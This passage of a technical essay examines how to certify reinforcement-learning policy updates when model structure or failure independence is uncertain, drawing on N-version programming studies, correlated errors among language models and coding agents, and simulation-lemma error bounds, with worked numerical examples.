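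As with the limit on a hidden common cause, a judgement can still be useful if the certificate shows how much the bound depends on it. In the example with ten bins and 27,000 steps, the bound on the effect of a reboot is 0.1 + 0.2L, where L is the most that either chance can change over the temperature range. The bound is 0.2 for L = 0.5 and 0.3 for L = 1. At L = 4.5 it reaches 1, so from there on it rules out nothing.

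## Whether independence can be verified at very low failure rates

Showing that a reboot changes a machine's chance of working by at most 0.2 is useful for estimating average earnings, but almost useless for certifying that an accident will happen at most once in a million hours. Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to certify learned policies. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, put the usual requirement for life-critical software at a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

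One proposed way to reach such rates was N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, the computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. A mistake by one team does no harm as long as the other teams' programs don't fail on the same input.

### Three versions and a vote

With three versions, the system fails on an input if at least two versions do:

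P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 · P(all three fail)

The first three terms count a triple failure three times, so the last term removes two of them.

Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, each pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², and the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. Under the independence assumption, this figure takes little testing to support, because only the failure rate of each version has to be tested. If a program handles n random inputs without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so three million inputs are enough for each version. At one input per second, that takes 35 days.

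Without independence, an engineer can't calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Each system failure requires at least two version failures, so the system's rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and that upper bound is half a million times the rate calculated under independence. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't determine where in this range the rate falls, because the joint-failure terms enter the formula directly rather than as products of numbers that are easy to measure.

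1. Whenever two versions fail together, the system fails. So no pair's joint failure rate can exceed the system's failure rate.
2. The system's failure rate is at most the sum of the three pairs' rates.
3. The largest pair's rate is therefore at least a third of the system's rate and at most equal to it.

Showing that the versions rarely fail together is therefore as hard, to within a factor of three, as showing that the system rarely fails. Testing a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹² directly takes about 10¹² inputs without a failure, or 32,000 years at one input per second. A formula that predicts the dependence from easily measured quantities would not help, because someone would have to check it at the same very low rates.

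Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours, which would take 1.1 million years to observe with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that few projects could afford more than ten copies, but copies of a learned policy cost much less, and a simulator can run faster than real time. A longer version of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, takes faster testing into account. If a system receives one input per hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 32 years on one simulator, or 12 days on a thousand running in parallel. However, these tests measure the policy's failure rate only in the simulator. Someone still has to show that the simulator reproduces rare events correctly, which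 requires data on those events from the real world.

### A century without a joint failure

Suppose each of three versions has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Now suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 300 times higher. As Butler and Finelli point out, one could test the system for 100 years and most likely not see a joint failure. The chance of seeing none in those roughly 877,000 hours is 92%.

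Over the century, the three versions would fail about 26 times in total, each time alone. With 95% confidence, this would show only that no more than about 11% of failures are shared, though a tester might well take it as proof of independence. In the example, the true share is about 0.3%, compared with 0.001% under independence.

An experiment can refute independence but cannot establish it at very low failure rates. Data on joint failures can only come from versions that fail together often enough to observe, and such a system is far less reliable than the ones in question. A result that supports independence therefore applies to unreliable systems and has to be extrapolated to reliable ones.

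### What happened when people tried it

In practice, independence failed even where it was easy to test. Knight and Leveson describe the best-known case in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the mid-1980s, 27 students at two universities worked from the same specification, each writing a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007, and six versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

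The students had worked separately, so why did their programs fail together? Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the standard explanation: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Then, for two versions A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

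where the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, each version has an even chance of failing on it, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on 0.05% of inputs. Independence predicts a joint failure on one input in four million, but the true figure is one in 4,000. The versions are independent given the input and strongly dependent overall, just like two machines that fail independently at each exact temperature but not within a temperature band.

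Most of the criticism of the experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had never tested for statistical independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. A NASA-led study of 20 further programs, with one of the critics on the team, also rejected independence.

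The critics also blamed the joint failures on casual methods and a small problem, whose specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in UCLA's latest study. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that the longer specification dictated algorithms, which leaves less room for diversity. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, because the critics offered no measurements showing that stricter methods remove joint failures.

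An objection from Joseph, one of the former students, deserves more credit. Joseph argued that a vote goes wrong only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but if there is a safe fallback, disagreement among the versions can trigger it, and then Joseph's definition of failure is the relevant one.

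Both sides' data are consistent with some benefit from voting. The average group of three versions failed on 40 inputs per million, about 17 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about one input per million, so dependence removed most of the theoretical benefit of voting.

### The same experiment with coding agents

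AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1980s specification to 69 combinations drawn from five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because most of the expected overlap comes from a single bad version that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that version, the expected number falls to about 31. The paper's counts of matching pairs imply that 16 versions, written in all three languages, failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle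 that passes through three points, when the specification refers to the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller.

Voting helped here too. The average version failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But 27 of the 48 versions never failed, so voting beats a version picked at random but not the best one. The best one is hard to identify, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 acceptance tests.

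Other measurements also show that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, since an unexpected event surprises every forecaster.

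All these studies concern failures that happen often enough to be counted. They are a good reason not to assume that a second AI model will catch the first one's mistakes independently. But they can't show how strong the dependence is at one failure in a billion, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave.

### Possible perfection in place of independence

Littlewood and Rushby accept the experimental results but think many people drew too gloomy a conclusion from them. Their argument grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which has two channels that can each shut the reactor down. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. For a channel like that, they propose asking how likely it is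 to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never fails. So the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
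3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, not something that happens on some demands and not on others. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand.
4. The system therefore fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities is not valid when hard demands make both channels fail at once. Hard demands don't invalidate multiplying one channel's failure probability by the probability that the other is imperfect, because a perfect channel handles every demand correctly.

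In reality, nobody knows p_A and p_B, and doubts about the two channels may be linked. For example, both design teams may have worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared faults and assume that the system then fails for certain. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates without shared faults, the bound is

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², this gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

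The weak point is that ordinary testing can supply only P_A, for which about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support a value of 10⁻³. No amount of testing can show that a program is perfect, since even three million successes are consistent with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. A mathematical proof covers only what is in the specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified channel, but admit that they have "little idea what values might be assessed in practice". Their range is again expert judgment without an error rate.

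C is just as hard to justify, and it limits what one can claim. Even if P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, giving a product of 10⁻⁸, the bound would stay near 10⁻⁵. The paper's example of a shared fault is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, though there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the two could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still counted it as healthy, and this same misjudgment disabled the backup.

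Butler and Finelli's conclusion still holds at 10⁻⁹, but the argument replaces a claim about how failures coincide in the world with a claim about a small program. People can inspect the program and try to prove the claim. For a policy update, the program could be a monitor that hands control back to the baseline policy when certain limits are crossed. This works only if the baseline is safe in the situations where it takes over. False alarms can also do damage by triggering unnecessary switches.

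### Which certificates need such low rates

The safety criterion for policy updates compares average rewards, and most averages don't need this kind of evidence. The table shows how many independent episodes a certificate needs at 95% confidence. These numbers hold if the new policy itself produces the episodes and, for the three kinds of harm, if none occurs during the test.

| Claim | Episodes needed | Time at one episode per hour |
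|---|---|---|
| Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.05 below the estimate | 600 | 25 days |
| Harm in at most one episode in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Harm in at most one episode in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| Harm in at most one episode in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A held-out test that uses no graph doesn't assume independence, but it still needs this many episodes, and usually more if they come from a different policy and have to be weighted.

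The two machines with a shared power supply show why wrongly assuming independence matters much less for an average. If the operator earns money for every working machine, a model that makes this mistake still gets the average earnings exactly right, because the average number working doesn't depend on whether they fail together. Now suppose the two machines hold the only copies of some records, and the harm to avoid is both being down at once. If each machine is down one step in 10,000, the same model puts the chance of this at one in 100 million, but the true chance could be as high as one in 10,000. Confirming the lower figure directly would take 300 million steps.

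The tolerance ε, which lets Simão and Spaan's method ignore weak influences, has the same problem. An ε of 0.1 may be acceptable for an average over a few steps, but it is 100,000 times larger than a one-in-a-million limit on the probability of harm. To certify that limit using a learned graph, an operator would have to bound the missing influences at about one in a million, which takes millions of observations of each relevant configuration.

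Average performance can also depend on rare harms. Suppose an ordinary episode scores between 0 and 1, but one in a million destroys the network and scores -100,000. Such disasters lower the average by 0.1 per episode, yet a log of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing none. To show that disasters lower the average by at most 0.05 per episode, the operator would need six million episodes without one. Ordinary amounts of data can therefore support a certificate for average performance only if no outcome is bad enough to matter at rates too low to detect in the log.

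## How much a wrong structure costs

A model that leaves out a weak influence is only slightly wrong, but its certificate may be more seriously wrong, depending largely on how long the error has to build up.

Suppose machine 5 fails 10% of the time when machine 2 is up and 11% of the time when machine 2 is down, and the log contains equal numbers of both cases. A model without the arrow from machine 2 to machine 5 estimates the probability of failure at 10.5% in every state. That is off by half a percentage point, and so is the estimated probability that machine 5 works, so the total absolute difference, η, is 0.01. A test at the 5% level needs about 20,000 observations with machine 2 up and another 20,000 with it down to have a 90% chance of detecting the influence.

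### From one step to a whole policy

The policy is fixed, the reward function is known, and all values lie between 0 and Vmax. V is the policy's value in the true environment, where the next-state probabilities are P, and V̂ is its value in the model, where they are P̂.

1. Each value is the present reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).
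2. In the first sum, the model puts at most η/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit changes the value by at most Vmax. The sum is at most ηVmax/2.
3. The second sum is an average of gaps between V and V̂, so it is at most the largest gap in any state. Call this D.
4. Therefore D ≤ γηVmax/2 + γD, which gives D ≤ γηVmax / (2(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the bound is 49.5% of Vmax, the most a policy can earn. So the bound allows a loss of nearly half of Vmax from missing an arrow that takes tens of thousands of observations to detect.

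This result is known as the simulation lemma, and it is somewhat too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh η/2 of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. At least 1 − η/2 of the overlap survives each step, and the largest possible error becomes

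Vmax · x / (1 + x), where x = γη / (2(1 − γ))

No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a model predicts that a network will earn 1 per step forever, but the real network has a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down permanently. The summed difference is 0.01. The predicted value is 100 and the real value is 66.9, so the error is exactly the 33% that the formula gives.

| γ | η | Simulation lemma, share of Vmax | Best possible bound |
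|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.5% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 500% | 83% |

A structural error is therefore slight only if η is small compared with 2(1 − γ). For a single decision with no later consequences, an η of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.5% of the range. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a similarly mild result, that the shortfall from the best policy grows linearly with small errors in a causal model. The paper excludes problems where the agent's decision affects the environment, so errors can't build up over later steps.

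The actual loss may be far below the bound. The two machines with a shared power supply had η = 0.19, for which the best possible bound at γ = 0.99 is 90% of Vmax, yet the model predicted their average earnings exactly. But the operator can't tell from η alone whether the loss is close to the bound or far below it.

### The part that more data do not remove

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, study models that are knowingly wrong in this way. They split the error of a factored model into two parts, one from ignoring correlation between variables that change at the same step and one from ignoring some of a variable's parents. The shared power supply is an error of the first kind, and the missing arrow from machine 2 is one of the second. Their main theorem bounds the error in the estimated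 values by

ε + γΔ_P/(1 − γ)² + Δ_R/(1 − γ)

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Δ_P and Δ_R measure the structural error in the transitions and rewards. More samples reduce ε and leave the other two terms as they are.

As printed, the theorem defines Δ_P as the largest error in any single next-state probability, which can understate the total error when there are many states. Suppose an action determines which half of 1,024 states the next state comes from, only states in one half give a reward, and the model ignores the action. No single probability is off by more than 2/1,024. With γ = 0.5, the theorem's bound on the structural error is 0.004, but the real error can be 1, half the value range. Using the summed difference η, as in the derivation above, avoids this problem.

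As expected, the best structure in the experiments depended on the amount of data. In a problem with four variables of five values each, a model that treated all four as separate was the most accurate with few samples, a model with two groups was best with a moderate number, and a model without any factoring was best with many. In a simulated wind farm with a battery, Lu and colleagues ignored the weak influence of wind power on electricity prices. With 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, this reduced penalty costs by 19.3% compared with the unfactored model. A wrong structure can therefore be worth using, but a certificate that relies on one has to state the error it introduces.

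It can do so with an explicit allowance:

V(new) ≥ V̂(new) − sampling error − Vmax · x / (1 + x)

Sampling error is the distance from the estimated model to the model that the estimates would converge to, and η (inside x) is the distance from that second model to the truth. Suppose the predicted improvement, after allowing for sampling error, is 10% of Vmax, and the baseline's value comes directly from its own logged returns. The certificate holds for any η up to 0.0022 if γ = 0.99, or up to 0.025 if γ = 0.9. The missing arrow to machine 5, with η = 0.01, would therefore invalidate the certificate at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9.

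Methods that take the worst case over a set of plausible models can include the allowance by enlarging the set. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this extension and warns about how to measure the error. Such methods often keep the models under which the log is reasonably likely. A model that gives zero probability to something that happened once gives the whole log zero probability, even if the model is otherwise almost perfect, so a small summed difference may not be enough to keep it in the set.

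### Measuring the error of a learned model

The allowance requires a value for η, which so far the user has had to supply. Delgrange and colleagues instead measure the model's error and include it in the guarantee. They work online, where the current policy keeps producing new data. An encoder compresses each state, for example a screen image, and a world model predicts the reward and the next compressed state. The reward loss L_R is the average absolute error in the predicted reward. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next compressed state. Both averages are over the situations the current policy encounters.

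Their theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus

ζ = T · ( L_R/γ + K·L_P ) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

where T is the average episode length and K reflects how sharply values can change between neighbouring compressed states. D is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any action more likely. The losses cover errors from any cause, including a wrong structure, and the user doesn't have to name the cause.

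The conditions are strict. The discount factor γ must exceed 1/2, the environment must restart from time to time, the encoder must stay fixed during the update, and nearby compressed states must behave similarly. D, the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action that the current policy takes 20% of the time can rise to at most 20.2%, and an action with probability zero must stay at zero.

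The bound can also be very loose. For example, ζ is about 30 when γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes last 100 steps, rewards are between 0 and 1, transitions are perfect and the average reward error is 0.001. No episode can earn more than about 63 under these settings, and adding up the reward errors directly, with an allowance for the change of policy, gives a total of less than 0.3.

The transition loss is hard to measure because the log records only one next state per step, not the distribution it came from. The paper gives a computable upper limit, which is the average distance between the actual next state and one generated by the model. If a machine fails 5% of the time, even a perfect model's generated outcome differs from the actual one in 9.5% of steps. An allowance based on this limit would therefore never fall to zero in a random environment.

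The experiments are mainly evidence that the approach trains good policies. Delgrange and colleagues built a maze with two branches that look equivalent under the old policy but require different final moves. PPO, a standard algorithm, merged the branches and scored about 4.8, while their method kept them apart and scored about 8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, their method matched or beat PPO and an earlier world-model method, but it discourages large policy changes with a penalty instead of enforcing the limit on D. A variant that improves the policy inside the world model, as in the theorem, learned sensible behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

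### When a small error grows

D is limited because the average error over the log is a poor guide to the error under a policy that visits different states. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how large that error can be, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a learner must choose between two predictors of success. The first is off by 0.05 everywhere. The second is perfect in 99% of the logged situations and off by just under 0.5 in the remaining 1%. The first has an average squared error of 0.0025 and the second slightly less, so least squares picks the second. If the new policy always ends up in the rare situations, the second predictor's error there is nearly ten times the first's. In general, if the new policy can visit a situation C times as often as the log does, choosing by least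 squares can make the squared error under that policy C times what it would have been with the other predictor.

The paper's remedy is to compare two predictors only where they clearly disagree. In this example, they do so only in the rare situations, where the first predictor does better. The squared error then stays within 17 times the unavoidable minimum, whatever C is. The method must compare every pair of predictors and doesn't appear to be computationally practical, but it shows that the growth can be avoided.

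In offline reinforcement learning, the same idea removes the growth if two conditions hold. Some available predictor must be nearly right everywhere, not just on average over the log. And no policy under consideration may visit any state-action pair more than C times as often as the log does. Amortila and colleagues note that replacing either condition with a common weaker one makes the growth unavoidable in the worst case. This is a problem for structure learned from data, because the usual scores for a graph are averages over the log.

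Other assumptions can make errors grow faster or slower. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that errors can grow geometrically with the number of steps when the learner represents values as weighted sums of given features. That is much faster than in the simulation lemma, which assumes that the transition model is nearly right in every state. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) reduces the growth for one family of smooth regression methods from a square root to a logarithm or a power of a logarithm, under extra assumptions.

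*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two problems that an operator might easily confuse. The remedy is more or better data if the model class is right but the log lacks the relevant actions, and a richer class if the log is adequate but the model class is wrong. Current theory does not fully describe how the two problems interact when they occur together, as they usually do for someone who relies on a learned graph to justify actions that the log rarely contains.

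### One update under all four views

Suppose the operator's network has two optional modes, A and B, each run by its own component. The network goes down only if both components fail during the same decision. The baseline switched each mode on at random in a tenth of decisions. Of 20,000 logged decisions, A was on in 2,000, B in 2,000 and both in 200. Each component failed in 100 of the 2,000 decisions that used it, and the two never failed together in the 200 decisions with both modes on. The proposed update switches both modes on for every decision, and the operator wants a 95% upper limit on the rate of joint failure.

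| Assumption | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent components, each unaffected by the other mode | 6.05% × 6.05% | 0.37% |
| None about the components | No joint failure in 200 cases | 1.5% |
| Any dependence between failures, but each component unaffected by the other mode | The smaller of 6.05% and 6.05% | 6% |

The 6.05% is the exact binomial upper limit for 100 failures in 2,000 cases at an error rate of 2.5%, chosen so that the error rates of the two limits add up to 5%. The second row comes from solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p.

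A simple version of the first view would test independence on the 200 joint cases and multiply if the test passes. Under independence with 5% failure rates, the expected number of joint failures is 0.5. Two or more would occur 9% of the time and three or more 1.4% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects independence only at three or more. Suppose the true rate of joint failure is 1%. This could happen if the components fail only in the hottest quarter of situations, where each independently fails 20% of the time. The test would still pass 68% of the time, and the operator would then certify a limit near 0.37%, which is below the true rate. The operator would therefore issue a wrong certificate about two times in three, despite having accepted an error rate of only one in twenty.

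The operator could instead use a tolerance to allow for some dependence, as Simão and Spaan do for weak influences. But 200 cases without a joint failure can't rule out a joint failure rate of 1.5%, so the tolerance has to cover the gap between 0.25% and 1.5%. Adding it to the product brings the limit back to about 1.5%, the same as without the structural assumption.

On the second view, passing the test is no evidence of independence, so the operator has to use the 6% limit or the direct count.

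The third view uses the direct count. The limit of 1.5% holds only if the operator chose the update without looking at the 200 outcomes. If the operator used 40 of them in the search, the remaining 160 give a limit of 1.9%.

The fourth view assumes the worst case that the data allow. Given only the separate records of A and B, that is a joint failure rate of 6%. When the joint cases are included, the data rule out any structure with a joint failure rate above about 1.5%, so the third and fourth views agree here.

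The harm from a wrong structure depends on how much is lost in a joint failure. Suppose the update gains one extra unit per decision. If the true rate of joint failure is 1%, the update is worthwhile when a joint failure loses less than 100 units. The certificate based on independence would approve the update for losses up to about 270 units, the direct count for losses up to 67, and the 6% limit for losses up to about 16. At a loss of 50 units, the false assumption does no harm, because the direct count would also approve the update. At a loss of 200, only the certificate based on independence would approve it, and the operator would lose one unit per decision on average.

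Assuming independence is tempting because it needs far less data. To reach 0.37% by direct count, the operator would need 809 joint cases without a joint failure. At one joint case per hundred decisions, collecting the 609 it still lacks would take another 60,900 decisions. Even if the components are independent, the chance of seeing no joint failures in 809 cases is only about one in eight.

### When both modes were never on together

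If the log instead contains 2,000 decisions with A alone, 2,000 with B alone and none with both, there are no joint cases to count, so a direct count can't give a limit below 100%. The 6% figure is no longer safe either, because it assumes that switching on B doesn't affect A's component, and the log now has no case that could show otherwise. The power supply may cope with one extra mode but fail under two. The logs would look the same whether joint failures in the network were rare or certain, so a valid procedure has a probability of at most δ of certifying a limit below 100%, however long the log is.

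A certificate that takes the structure as given does not reveal this. Simão and Spaan's algorithm for known structure would treat the untried combination as known if 2,000 cases of each mode passed its threshold. The original SL procedure, which learns the structure, would return "I do not know" if the modes were among its variables, but the relaxed version would skip the missing comparison.

Doctors face this problem when they combine treatments. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, estimate the value of a combination as a sum with one term per treatment:

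Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + … + q_D(s, a_D)

They prove that the sum is exact if the transitions, the rewards and the policy all split into separate parts, one for each treatment. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also derive a necessary condition, but checking it requires the exact probabilities of the environment. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives causal conditions for a similar decomposition, which rule out hidden common causes.

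Adding the modes' separate rewards can identify the best action and still give the wrong value for it. Suppose each mode alone yields 1 and both together yield 2 + β, where β is the interaction. Someone who has seen only single modes predicts 2 for the pair and switches both on. This is the best choice as long as β is at least −1, a threshold that Tang and colleagues also find in a two-treatment example. But at β = −1 the pair yields only 1, so a certificate guaranteeing more than 1 would be false. The sign and rough size of an interaction may be enough to find a good policy, but a certificate needs a limit on the interaction.

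In a simulator of sepsis with three treatments, summing one estimate per treatment gave better policies than estimating all eight combinations separately when the log had fewer than 5,000 episodes. With more data, the sum eventually did worse because its bias stayed the same. Its advantage was clearest when the log never contained the best action. On records of 19,287 intensive-care patients, the learned policy had an estimated score of 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, against 90.3 for the clinicians. That difference is well within the noise, because the estimate has an effective sample size of about 178 from 2,894 test patients.

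Tang and colleagues justify the sum with medical knowledge rather than the log, noting for example that fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure through different mechanisms. They advise against the method when two drugs each raise blood pressure alone but lower it together. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) also finds such sums reasonable when sub-actions interact weakly, and adds that true independence may be rare in practice.

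### What each fallback still guarantees

The operator has three reasonable options when the log doesn't contain the combination.

The first option is to keep the baseline's behaviour there and never switch on both modes at once. The update may still use A or B alone more often, and its certificate needs no assumption about joint effects. However, nobody learns whether the combination is good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which methods that maximise a lower confidence bound can compete with any policy that the data cover well. If the best policy uses both modes, there is no guarantee on how far these methods will fall short of it.

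The operator can also allow for a stated amount of dependence. Suppose an engineer asserts that each component fails at most 1.5 times as often when the other mode is on, and that joint failures are at most three times as common as under independence. The limit is then 3 × 1.5² × 0.37%, or about 2.5%. With the first assertion alone, it is 9%. As with the limit on a hidden common cause, the operator can't confirm the engineer's figures from the log. To certify a limit of 2%, the combined factor, which is 6.75 here, must be no more than about 5.5.

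The remaining option is to collect a little new data by switching on both modes for randomly chosen decisions and stopping at the first joint failure. If failures are visible immediately, this causes at most one joint failure, however bad the combination is. The resulting certificate requires no assumptions about the components.

| Limit to certify | Trials needed, all without joint failure | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.25% |
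|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 86% |
| 1.5% | 199 | 61% |
| 1% | 299 | 47% |
| 0.37% | 809 | 13% |

| Fallback | What it still guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Never use both modes | The original safety promise, at the stated δ | The log's record of each mode alone |
| Tolerate bounded dependence | Joint failure below 2.5% | The engineer's two limits |
| Run 299 clean trials | Joint failure below 1% | Trials that resemble later use |

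When decisions are separate, the operator can try the combination without violating the safety criterion. A policy that follows the baseline but switches on both modes with probability 1% can lose at most 1% of the value range, however badly the combination performs. If the tolerated loss ζ is at least that large, the operator can certify this policy without any data on the combination, and the next 20,000 decisions will supply about 200 trials. The loss can be much larger when decisions have lasting effects. If a single trial could permanently destroy the network, the same policy could lose about half of Vmax with γ = 0.99, so the operator should run the trials on a spare network or in episodes that end with a full reset.
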